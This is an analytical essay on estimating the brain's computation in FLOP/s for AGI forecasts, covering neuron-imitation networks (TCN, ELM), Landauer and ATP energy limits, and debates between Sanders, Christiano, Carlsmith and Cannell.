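Sanders's point about simulating in both directions is the most fundamental, because it casts doubt on using the computation needed for imitation as a measure at all. Needing 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron doesn't show that the real one is 1,000 times as powerful. If it also took 1,000 real neurons to imitate one artificial neuron exactly, the same reasoning would show that the artificial one is more powerful, which is a contradiction. At least some of the computation must go into making one kind of machinery behave like another, and a computer that does the brain's tasks in its own way wouldn't need that part.

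Sanders estimated that lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, to somewhere between 1e18 and 1e20 FLOP/s, would add 10 to 20 percentage points to their 16% probability of cheap enough AGI, without much effect on the later steps. With their other probabilities unchanged, the overall forecast would rise from 0.4% to between 0.65% and 0.9%, still below the 1% in the essay's title. Even the bottom of the new range for the brain is 1,000 times Carlsmith's best guess.

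### The wider range for AGI

The narrow range for the brain is separate from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's much wider range for AGI's running compute, the FLOP/s needed to operate it in real time. They cover roughly four orders of magnitude in either direction by assigning a 10% chance to each of ten steps, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less to 1e25 or more.

They give several reasons why AGI could need much less computation than a brain. Computers already have efficient methods for some of the brain's work, such as arithmetic. An AGI could also leave out functions that a job doesn't require, whereas a call-centre worker's brain keeps running its visual cortex, sense of smell and athletic reflexes throughout a call. Current AI systems often work with words and records, which already describe the world in compressed form, so they may have less raw sensory data to process.

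However, engineers have had trouble matching evolved systems such as muscles and photosynthesis, and early AGIs might be just as inefficient compared with brains. Sanders said in the discussion that the wide range applies only to AGIs built by 2043. He expects the first ones to be "horribly inefficient by later standards", with compute requirements falling quickly afterwards.

The wide range covers uncertainty about how AGI will compare with the brain, but the estimate for the brain stays fixed at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Another commenter objected to this after trying the essay's online calculator. Users could choose how much compute AGI would need "relative to a human brain", but they couldn't change the brain figure, so someone who thought the brain did much less computation would have to enter a low ratio. The commenter guessed that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probability would have been two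 or three times as high if they had included their own uncertainty about the brain.

Their wide range only just reaches the earlier brain estimates. They give a total probability of 10% to values at or below 1e16 FLOP/s, which include both of Cotra's figures and most of Carlsmith's preferred range. If they had started the same ten steps from Cotra's estimate, without their two corrections, the steps would have run from 1e11 to 1e20.

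## How much computation a single neuron performs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factor of 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons comes from a single experiment. Other researchers have since matched its result using a network with about 1/2,000 as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factor of 100 for computing between spikes depends on how much of a neuron a program has to update when no spike has arrived.

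### The experiment behind the factor of 1,000

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the cortex of a rat. Every input and output came from a computer simulation of the cell, which Hay and colleagues had published in 2011. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mistakenly write that the networks predicted "in-vitro data", which would mean recordings from living tissue in a dish. The journal version they cite, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), lists "compartmental model" among its keywords, the technical name for a simulation that divides a neuron into many small electrical sections.

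The mistake matters because a network trained on a simulation can learn only what the simulation includes. Hay's model is detailed, with the shape of a real cell and 12 ion channels in each section of dendrite. But Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, didn't think it was obvious that such simulations capture what a neuron does.

Beniaguev and colleagues divided time into milliseconds and fed the simulated cell random trains of spikes. The input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses, which push the cell towards firing, each active once a second, and 2,000 inhibitory synapses, which hold it back, each active four times a second. Together they delivered about 16 spikes per millisecond. The artificial networks received the same spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell fired. The cell fired about once a second.

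The team first tried to imitate the integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simple model in which inputs add up, the total leaks away, and the neuron fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit between input and output imitated it very well. The pyramidal cell was much harder, and fully connected networks of many widths and depths failed. A temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies learned filters to a window of recent input at every millisecond, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. The factor of 1,000 presumably comes from the total of 896 units. *In the Spotlight*, a page from ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the team works, gives 600 to 900 for the published version.

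The TCN accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.9911. AUC is the chance that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The cell fires about once per second, so about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contain no spike, and even the strict 0.2% false-alarm rate that the team chose produces about two false spikes per second. Some of these are real spikes that the network placed a millisecond too early or too late.

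Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. The current they let into the cell depends on the local voltage, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had before, with an AUC of 0.9913. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units, so the complexity seems to arise when many such branches act together. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) also reported that the team traced the complexity to the dendritic trees and NMDA receptors.

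### From network size to FLOP/s

Carlsmith converted the TCN into FLOP/s by counting its multiplications per millisecond. The first layer has 1,278 input channels and 128 units, and each unit receives 35 milliseconds of input, so the layer needs 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million. He rounded the total to 10 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network performs about 2e7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, that comes to 2e21 FLOP/s.

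Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favour this estimate, which is the highest of Carlsmith's figures. Carlsmith found it suggestive but did not treat it as strong evidence. He instead bases his view that the brain is unlikely to need more than 1e21 FLOP/s mainly on arguments about the brain's energy supply.

The sum implies about 9 million parameters, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the network has hundreds of thousands. The sum also suggests that removing the NMDA receptors reduced the computation by much less than the sevenfold drop in units. If the smaller network also took 35 milliseconds of input, it would still need the first layer's 5.7 million multiplications, so the total would fall by less than 40%.

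Multiplying by 1e11 also assumes that every neuron is as hard to imitate as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Leaving out the 80% of neurons in the cerebellum, most of which appear to have few synapses, would reduce the total to about 4e20 FLOP/s.

### A much smaller network

Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network probably existed, and they released their data so that others could look for it. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023).

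A TCN has no memory, so it reprocesses a window of past input every millisecond. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead keeps a running summary of past input. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades over about 5 milliseconds. A small network with 40 hidden units combines these traces with the contents of 20 memory units to update those units, which fade at different rates learned in training. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

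This model needed about 53,000 parameters to match the TCN's accuracy. A second version, the Branch-ELM, needed about 8,000. It first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a stretch of dendrite might, and passes only the totals to the small network. A version with 45 branches and 15 memory units scored 0.9915 with 5,329 parameters. The Branch-ELM relies on information about which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues scrambled the order of the synapses.

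These models use each parameter about once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the number of parameters gives a rough count of FLOP per millisecond. The table gives this estimate for every network that passed the accuracy threshold, including an LSTM, a standard type of network with memory.

| Network | Parameters | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
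|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | about 10 million | 2e7 | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e5 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1e5 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 2e4 | 2e7 | 2e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1e4 | 1e7 | 1e18 |

Even the LSTM, which Spieler and colleagues included only as a baseline, reduces the brain estimate by a factor of 40, and the smallest Branch-ELM reduces it by a factor of about 2,000. Fading the traces adds a few thousand FLOP per millisecond, and a cell with 10,000 separately adjustable synapses would need more parameters than one with 1,278 input channels. These corrections might double or triple the lowest figures.

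Newer models of single neurons do not change these totals, because they imitate different behavior. *NOBLE* (2025), by Ghafourpour and colleagues, trained one network to reproduce the voltage of 50 simulated versions of an inhibitory neuron in response to an injected electric current. The network therefore does not have to combine thousands of synaptic signals along the dendrites, which is what made the pyramidal cell hard to imitate. It also worked on 10 versions it had not seen and ran 4,200 times faster than the original simulation. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from one neuron to a whole cell type.

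### Why the smallest known network is an upper bound

The Branch-ELM is the smallest network found so far, and a better design may need less computation. Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their own network an upper bound on the cell's complexity, and noted that they had tried only two types of network. The original simulation takes far more computation than the TCN, so an estimate of the cell's complexity made before 2020 from the computation needed to simulate it would have been even higher.

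The upper bound also depends on how accurate the imitation has to be. Spieler and colleagues used 0.991 because Beniaguev and colleagues had treated that score as good enough. Earlier studies used looser standards and smaller models. In a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues, a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in a detailed simulated neuron's output, and a single-layer network accounted for 82%. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted another simulated neuron's voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function. Neither study tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond from a realistic number of synapses, so their results don't contradict the later work. A stricter standard than 0.991 might require a larger network than the Branch-ELM.

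The figure of 5,329 parameters is an upper bound only for this simulated rat cell under random input. Real neurons could require more computation if they do useful things that the simulation leaves out.

### Time steps and events

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can multiply by 100 decisions per second without counting the same work twice because they start from Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s, which allows one FLOP per second for each of a neuron's 10,000 or so synapses. Starting from Carlsmith's 2e21 FLOP/s would double-count, because that figure already includes running the TCN 1,000 times per second.

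The TCN's total splits into similar factors. Each time it runs, it performs about 1.8e7 FLOP, or 1,800 FLOP for each of 10,000 synapses. It runs 1,000 times a second, and 1e15 × 1,800 × 1,000 is about 2e21. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 1,000 is close to the first factor (1,800) and their 100 is lower than the second (1,000), so they have not counted anything twice, and their estimate is too low as a description of the TCN.

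However, the smallest Branch-ELM performs only about 1e4 FLOP each time it runs, or roughly one per synapse. This reduces Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's factor of 1,000 for complexity to about 1. If their factor of 100 stayed the same, their range of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s would become 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s.

The remaining factor of 100 is also partly avoidable. Only about 16 spikes arrive each millisecond, so nearly all of the roughly 10,000 synapses are idle. In the Branch-ELM, all the traces fade at the same rate and the model adds them up along each branch. A program could therefore get exactly the same result by keeping one running total per branch and updating it only for fading and arriving spikes. It would still have to run the small network that updates the memory units, which takes about 4,600 FLOP per millisecond in the smallest version. Including the synapses, the computation takes about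 5,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 5e6 FLOP/s per neuron and 5e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

The same rearrangement would reduce the ordinary ELM's computation even more, from about 1e5 to about 4,000 FLOP per millisecond, and would not require knowing which synapses are neighbours. These savings are calculated, not measured. Spieler and colleagues say only that an optimised version could need fewer FLOP.

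A program simulating a neuron can skip idle synapses, but it has to keep updating the cell's internal state, which changes between spikes. Carlsmith's study illustrates the difference with an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, who thought that dendrites could not add much computation. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of places where signals combine nonlinearly can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear step takes ten. A neuron without dendrites then needs 1,010 FLOP per update. Grouping the inputs into ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises this to 1,120, and even one nonlinear step per input would raise it by only a factor of about 11.

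But this comparison assumes that the program processes every input at every step. Suppose it instead processes an input only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs is active once a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and adding it takes one FLOP. If the neuron has 100 branches and the program has to recalculate each one every millisecond, the branches take 1,000 FLOP. Dendrites can therefore multiply the FLOP count by 1,000 in this kind of program, even though they add little when every input is processed at every step. Carlsmith acknowledges this but notes that many models of dendrites use fewer branches, and that the branches may not need to be updated every millisecond.

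At 5e6 FLOP/s and 16,000 arriving spikes per second, the ELM uses about 300 FLOP per spike, three times Carlsmith's upper allowance for a synapse. Carlsmith separately allows each neuron up to about 1e6 FLOP/s for computing when it fires. That is roughly the computation needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that produce a spike, and the ELM uses about five times as much. Imitating a pyramidal cell to the millisecond therefore takes somewhat more computation than Carlsmith's preferred range allows, but much less than a whole-brain estimate of 1e20 FLOP/s would imply.

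### Imitating a neuron and doing its job

A total of 5e17 FLOP/s is still 500 times Carlsmith's best guess of 1e15. Much of that difference is the extra computation required for accuracy. Spieler and colleagues fitted the simpler integrate-and-fire model to the same data, and it scored only 0.91. That model takes about 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, plus one for each of the 16 arriving spikes, or 2e15 to 3e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The choice between a few times 1e15 and 5e17 therefore depends on whether the brain's tasks require the accuracy that the simpler model lacks.

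Nobody knows how accurate a model of a neuron has to be. Neuroscientists usually don't know what task a given neuron helps with, so they can't check whether the brain would still perform that task if the model replaced the neuron. High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model gets the important cases right. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that standard accuracy scores ignore the meaning of a signal, so a model of vision could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

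Less accuracy may be enough. In one large simulation, Izhikevich and Edelman altered a single spike, and within half a second the whole network's pattern of firing was different. Random noise in real brains constantly shifts the timing of spikes, yet people can still think. This suggests that much of the brain's work does not depend on the exact millisecond of each spike. Carlsmith guesses that getting a neuron's average firing rate right is enough in many cases, though not all. But in barn owls and some other animals, neurons that locate sounds rely on very precise timing.

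Small circuits with known functions offer some evidence. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythms, so a program could reproduce them without copying each cell closely. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautioned that its biological details help it move smoothly between rhythms, and that most models fail to reproduce these transitions. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to calculate logarithms and products through complicated processes in its dendrites and cell body. A computer could do these calculations in a few operations.

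Carlsmith and Sanders both point out that the amount of computation needed to imitate something doesn't measure what it can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Spieler and colleagues similarly note that their own test, predicting another neuron's output, is not a task a neuron has to perform.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that would measure capability more directly. If a pyramidal cell is equivalent to a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach a single cell to recognise handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success would be very strong evidence for the higher estimates, while Christiano was very sceptical that it would work. Spieler and colleagues did train single ELM neurons on difficult tasks, including adding two spoken digits, and the neurons often did well. But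 adding digits needed a larger model than imitating the rat cell did, and biologists do not think neurons use this training method. The results are therefore better evidence about the ELM as an artificial network than about the cell that inspired it.

### What could raise the estimate

The strongest biological case for higher figures involves dendrites. In 2017, Moore and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of living rats and found five times as many spikes there as in the cell bodies during sleep, and ten times as many while the rats explored. The team suggested that these spikes might use most of the energy in neural tissue. If so, they probably do something useful, because the brain's energy supply is limited. A count of spikes arriving at synapses misses this activity. The TCN and the ELM do account for it, to the extent that the simulation they were trained on includes it.

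Human neurons may also be harder to imitate than the rat neuron in that simulation. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained the same three-layer network on detailed simulations of 24 neurons and scored each neuron by how badly the network did. The score is 1 when the AUC is 0.9 and falls to 0.5 when the AUC is 0.99. Half of the neurons were human and half were from rats, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a paper on the same measure, reports significantly higher scores for the human neurons, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors.

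That is a good reason to treat the ELM totals as too low for human pyramidal cells, but it doesn't establish by how much, because the score measures how well one fixed network performs, not how large a network would have to be to reach 0.991. If a human cell needed ten times as much computation as the rat cell, the event-based total would rise to 5e18 FLOP/s. To bring the total to 1e20 FLOP/s, a human cell would have to need 200 times as much as the rat cell.

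The other part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case for complex neurons is synaptic proteins, which could add a lot of computation if they work fast enough. A synapse contains hundreds of these proteins, drawn from about 2,000 that vary between types of synapse. Suppose a program tracked 500 quantities at each of 1e15 synapses. Updating each quantity once a second, at one FLOP each, would take 5e17 FLOP/s. Updating them every millisecond would take 5e20 FLOP/s, which is inside Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. The higher figure is justified only if the proteins change a synapse's signals from one millisecond to the next in ways that a simpler rule could not summarise.

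Many of the proteins may have other jobs. Keeping a synapse's strength stable while the cell replaces its worn-out parts is difficult, as Carlsmith notes, and changing that strength during learning also requires machinery. But some neuroscientists suspect that molecular processes do a lot of computation. The ELM result isn't evidence against this, because the ELM imitates a cell whose synapses don't learn. Neither the TCN nor the ELM provides an upper bound on the computation involved in learning.

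Glia are less likely to change the total much, because there are only about as many of them as neurons. If each one needed as much computation as an ELM neuron, the event-based estimate would double to 1e18 FLOP/s. Glia would raise it to 1e20 only if each needed about 200 times as much computation as a neuron, while using a small fraction of the energy.

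## The upper bound set by the brain's energy supply

Experiments on single neurons can't rule out that proteins, glia and other machinery that nobody has modelled well do a great deal of computation. A limit based on energy would cover all of it, because every process in the brain draws on the same 10 to 20 watts. Carlsmith therefore tries the "limit method", which divides the brain's power by the least energy that physics allows for one step of computation.

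Some physical limits are too loose to help with forecasting. Carlsmith cites Lloyd's 2000 calculation that a one-kilogram laptop could in principle perform up to 5e50 operations per second, with a memory that "looks like a thermonuclear explosion". A similar ceiling applies to the brain, which weighs about 1.5 kilograms. The Landauer limit gives a much lower ceiling because it starts from the power the brain actually uses.

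### The least heat from erasing a bit

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it held. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has only one afterwards. The laws of physics don't let two different states of the world merge into one, so the difference must survive in the motions of the molecules around the cell. Those surroundings now have twice as many possible arrangements as before. Physicists call the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements entropy, so the reset raises the entropy of the surroundings.

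Raising entropy takes energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, the physicist Jared Kaplan gives the example of gas molecules, which all lie on the floor when they have no energy and can bounce around in many more ways as they gain it. Temperature determines how much energy a given increase in entropy takes. According to Landauer's principle, doubling the number of arrangements at temperature T takes k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69.

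The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, so erasing one bit gives off at least 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3e-21 joules. Dividing 20 watts by 3e-21 joules gives a ceiling of about 7e21 erasures per second. Cold weather doesn't raise this ceiling. The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them.

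The brain also uses energy for things other than computing. By the rough estimates Carlsmith cites, upkeep such as making proteins and fats takes about 40% of the brain's energy. In one breakdown for the cortex, 25% goes to upkeep, 15% to maintaining the voltage of resting cells, 16% to spikes and 44% to synapses. Spikes mostly carry information from one place to another, so a strict count might include only the energy used at synapses. If the whole brain divided its energy like the cortex, that would leave about 9 watts and a ceiling of 3e21 erasures per second. These deductions only halve the ceiling. The amount of energy each signal uses accounts for much more of the gap between the ceiling and the brain's useful computation.

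### From erasures to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP erases information because it turns two numbers into one. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, nobody can tell whether the inputs were 58 and 23 or 60 and 21. When the inputs and the answer each have 8 bits, the operation erases at least 8 bits. On that assumption, a machine running on the brain's power could do at most about 9e20 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

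Real circuits erase many more bits because they also discard intermediate results. The most efficient digital multiplier in one comparison that Carlsmith cites erases 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, which is 512 erasures for 8-bit numbers. Current chips erase roughly one bit every time a transistor switches. Christiano put the total at about 100,000 erasures per FLOP when he discussed the 2023 forecast with Sanders.

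| Erasures per FLOP | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts | Least power for 1e20 FLOP/s | Least power for 1e21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7e21 | 0.3 W | 3 W |
| 8 (minimum for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic) | 9e20 | 2.4 W | 24 W |
| 16 (minimum for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic) | 4e20 | 4.8 W | 48 W |
| 512 (efficient 8-bit digital multiplier) | 1e19 | 150 W | 1,500 W |
| 100,000 (Christiano's figure for current chips) | 7e16 | 30,000 W | 300,000 W |

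The upper bound set by 20 watts therefore ranges from 7e16 to 7e21 FLOP/s, depending on how many bits each FLOP erases. This range spans five orders of magnitude, as does the gap between the estimates of 1e15 and 1e20 FLOP/s.

Every row also describes a computer that performs FLOP, but the brain might work in some other way. Carlsmith extends his bridge comparison to make this point. If each brick takes a pound of mortar and the builders of a brick bridge used at most 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. But if the bridge is made of steel, we can't work out from the amount of mortar how many bricks would replace it.

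Carlsmith needs two assumptions to get from 7e21 bit erasures per second to an upper bound of 7e21 FLOP/s. The smallest useful step in the brain must erase at least one bit on average, and one FLOP must be enough to reproduce what matters about such a step. He finds both assumptions plausible, but Landauer's principle doesn't imply either.

### Computing without erasing

In reversible computing, a program avoids erasing anything by always keeping enough information to work backwards from its results. Saved values pile up during a long calculation, but the program can clear them by running its steps in reverse. The extra work seems modest, perhaps a small multiple of the original running time and circuit size, although some researchers still dispute parts of the theory.

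So the difficulty of a calculation doesn't determine how many bits it must erase. Factoring a large number into two primes can take an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the result loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives the original number back.

Christiano told Open Philanthropy that Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, can't by itself put an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He imagined proteins that carried out large matrix multiplications, the main operation in artificial neural networks, without erasing anything. These multiplications would have to be invertible, but in his view invertible ones are just as useful for deep learning. He also didn't accept that erasing bits is the natural way to compute, since brains might have relied on reversible components from the start if evolution had found them.

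Christiano nevertheless thought it very unlikely that the brain does this, and expected most physicists, chemists and computer engineers to agree. Much of what a brain does is throw information away. In Riedel's example, a rock is flying towards someone's head, and the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons reaching the eye to a decision to dodge left or right. A neuron's voltage also resets after every spike, which destroys whatever record it held of earlier inputs. Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in computing systems generally, because they rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it.

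### How much energy the brain's signals use

A program that erases no bits saves energy only if the hardware wastes almost none, and such hardware is extremely hard to build. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, told an interviewer that these machines would need engineering precise enough to make today's best chips look like chiselled stone tablets. A V100 uses 3e-12 joules per FLOP, about a billion times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

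Neurons also use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Lennie that one spike in the cortex uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, where kT is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, so the spike uses about 6e10 kT. If a spike carries 10 bits, as Christiano estimated from its timing, the Landauer limit for erasing them is about 7 kT, and the spike uses nearly 9 billion times that much. Even if we count the spike as 10,000 separate messages, one for each synapse it reaches, it uses almost a million times the minimum energy.

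The brain uses much of this energy to make its signals reliable. Molecules in warm tissue jostle, so a signal has to be large to stand out from the noise, and Kaplan pointed out that the extra energy becomes waste heat. He thought that basically every process in the brain works this way. Synapses also rely on diffusion, the random spreading of molecules, which always increases entropy. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they register. At that rate, 20 watts would support roughly 5e13 to 5e16 bits per second. This is close to the range Carlsmith reached by counting synaptic events, but he wasn't sure what Laughlin and colleagues counted as registering a bit, so the match may not mean much.

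ATP gives a more useful ceiling than the Landauer limit. At 25 kT per molecule, 20 watts correspond to about 2e20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he would be "very willing to bet" that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. If he is right, 2e19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. However, his bet rests on a judgement about how well biological machinery works, not on a law of physics.

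By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, however, cells use only about ten times the Landauer limit for each amino acid they add to a protein. Frank thought some brain processes might waste very little energy and contribute to computation. Kaplan was sceptical of such examples, noting that a process can be reversible in the sense that it can be undone, like a zipper, and still give off a lot of heat. He also doubted that neurons perform large amounts of hidden internal computation, since they are fairly similar across species. Anyone who thinks they do would need to explain when this computation evolved and why animals with very few neurons would have it.

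Kaplan thought the brain's actual computation was almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the Landauer ceiling. He compared the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Still, he thought the method was a helpful reply to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching the brain's computation would take a very detailed simulation of its biology.

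Carlsmith concludes that the brain's tasks are very unlikely to require more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He relies mostly on the experts' confidence and on how much energy the brain's parts use, and says Landauer's principle plays only an indirect role. He also considers lower ceilings of 1e21 FLOP/s, roughly the limit for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, and 1e20 FLOP/s, which assumes at least one ATP molecule per FLOP. He thinks both are probably more than the brain's tasks require. These two figures are also the ends of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat as their best estimate.

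### The heat objection to the 2023 range

In the forum discussion of the 2023 forecast, Christiano used the Landauer limit to question whether the brain could do 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s of useful computation. He assumed that a 16-bit FLOP erases at least 16 bits, so at the low end of the range the brain would have to erase at least 1.6e21 bits per second. At 3e-21 joules per bit, that takes about 5 watts, which he called nearly half of the brain's power, though it is a quarter if the brain uses 20 watts. The high end would take 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. He asked whether he had made a mistake.

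Sanders asked where the 16 bits of information are lost when a computer replaces two numbers, A and B, with A and A × B. He had studied the Landauer limit during his physics PhD and considered it "more irrelevant than often supposed". He didn't expect an answer to his question to change anyone's view of when AGI will arrive.

Sanders is right about the physics. Anyone who has A and A × B can recover B by dividing, unless A is zero, and rounding usually destroys little information. A brain might work a bit like this, since a synapse keeps its strength after a spike has passed, just as his computer keeps A. Sixteen erasures per FLOP is therefore not a physical minimum, and Christiano's calculation doesn't prove that 1e21 FLOP/s is impossible on 20 watts. Lower precision would also reduce the power needed, to 12 watts for 1e21 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and 4 erasures per FLOP.

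But Sanders's example only postpones the erasure. A neuron's voltage fades within a fraction of a second, and new spikes constantly replace old ones, so the information needed to reverse the calculation soon disappears. To avoid using energy on that erasure, the brain would have to run its steps backwards, and nobody has found any sign that it does.

We can also ignore erasures and divide the brain's power by the proposed FLOP/s. At 1e20 FLOP/s, 20 watts provides 2e-19 joules per FLOP, or the energy of about two ATP molecules. At 1e21, one molecule would have to power five FLOP. A V100 uses more than ten million times as much energy per FLOP as the brain could use at 1e20 FLOP/s. The brain seems unlikely to be that much more efficient than a chip, since a single spike uses billions of ATP molecules.

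A rate of 1e20 FLOP/s is hard to reconcile with Sanders's view that the brain does not operate at the Landauer limit. If a FLOP erases 16 bits, a brain that does 1e20 FLOP/s on 20 watts is within a factor of about four of that limit, even if it uses no energy for upkeep. A brain a thousand times less efficient than the limit could do at most about 4e17 FLOP/s at 16 bits erased per FLOP.

Sanders could resolve the conflict by saying that the brain's steps are nothing like FLOP. Some physical processes do arithmetic very efficiently. In an analog circuit, which represents numbers as currents or voltages, joining two wires adds their currents. Carlsmith cites an estimate that multiplying two currents to 8-bit precision takes 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit needs about 3,000. A neuron could likewise use little energy to do something that a digital computer needs a million FLOP to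 imitate.

On that reading, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s violates no physical law, because the brain does not spend energy performing those FLOP. But the range then measures how much computation a digital computer needs to imitate neurons, and the brain's energy budget is no evidence that the imitated details are useful. Christiano's objection is therefore strong against the claim that the brain carries out 1e20 or more useful steps per second, each worth a FLOP, but much weaker against the claim that a digital copy of every neuron would need that many FLOP/s.

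### Cannell's argument that the brain is near practical limits

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks the brain is close to the limits of efficiency. But his reasoning leads to a low estimate of its computation, because he thinks the practical minimum energy for a useful operation is far above the Landauer limit.

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* begins with reliability. A physical bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random heat will flip it. Cannell measures these barriers in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6e-19 joules. With a barrier of 0.02 eV, about the Landauer limit at room temperature, the bit is wrong 49% of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 eV the error rate is 1%, and he treats 1 eV, about 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for high reliability. If erasing each bit took 1 eV, Christiano's low-end figure of 5 watts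 would become about 250 watts.

Cannell then estimates the minimum power the brain's parts should need. Moving bits along the brain's wiring should take 0.1 to 1 watt, depending on reliability. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier that represents a number by how many charged particles cross the membrane. This count fluctuates randomly by about its square root, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes about 256 × 256, or 65,000, particles. He rounds this to 100,000 and says it matches estimates for real synapses. At 0.1 eV per particle, he gets another 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size.

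He made this argument because of its implications for AI. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, computer hardware could keep improving for decades after matching it, and AI systems might then far surpass people. If the brain is near the limit, hardware that matched it would have little room left to improve.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each part of the physics:

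- A reliable bit needs a high barrier, but a computer doesn't have to lose all of that energy when it erases the bit. It can recover everything except the Landauer minimum.
- Multiplication doesn't have to be analog. By Cannell's method an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 eV, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 eV.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

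Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose the whole energy of each bit and also lose energy sending signals through wires, and said the brain is one. He rejected the 0.32 eV figure because it ignores reliability and the wiring inside a real multiplier. Another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic limits" is misleading shorthand for a claim about conventional machines, and Cannell agreed that he should at least add "for conventional computation".

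The reply refutes the idea that physics rules out a machine much more efficient than the brain, since future engineers might recover the energy in each bit or use superconducting wires. It does less to weaken Cannell's argument as evidence about how much the brain computes, because the brain has no superconductors and nobody has shown that it recovers the energy in its signals.

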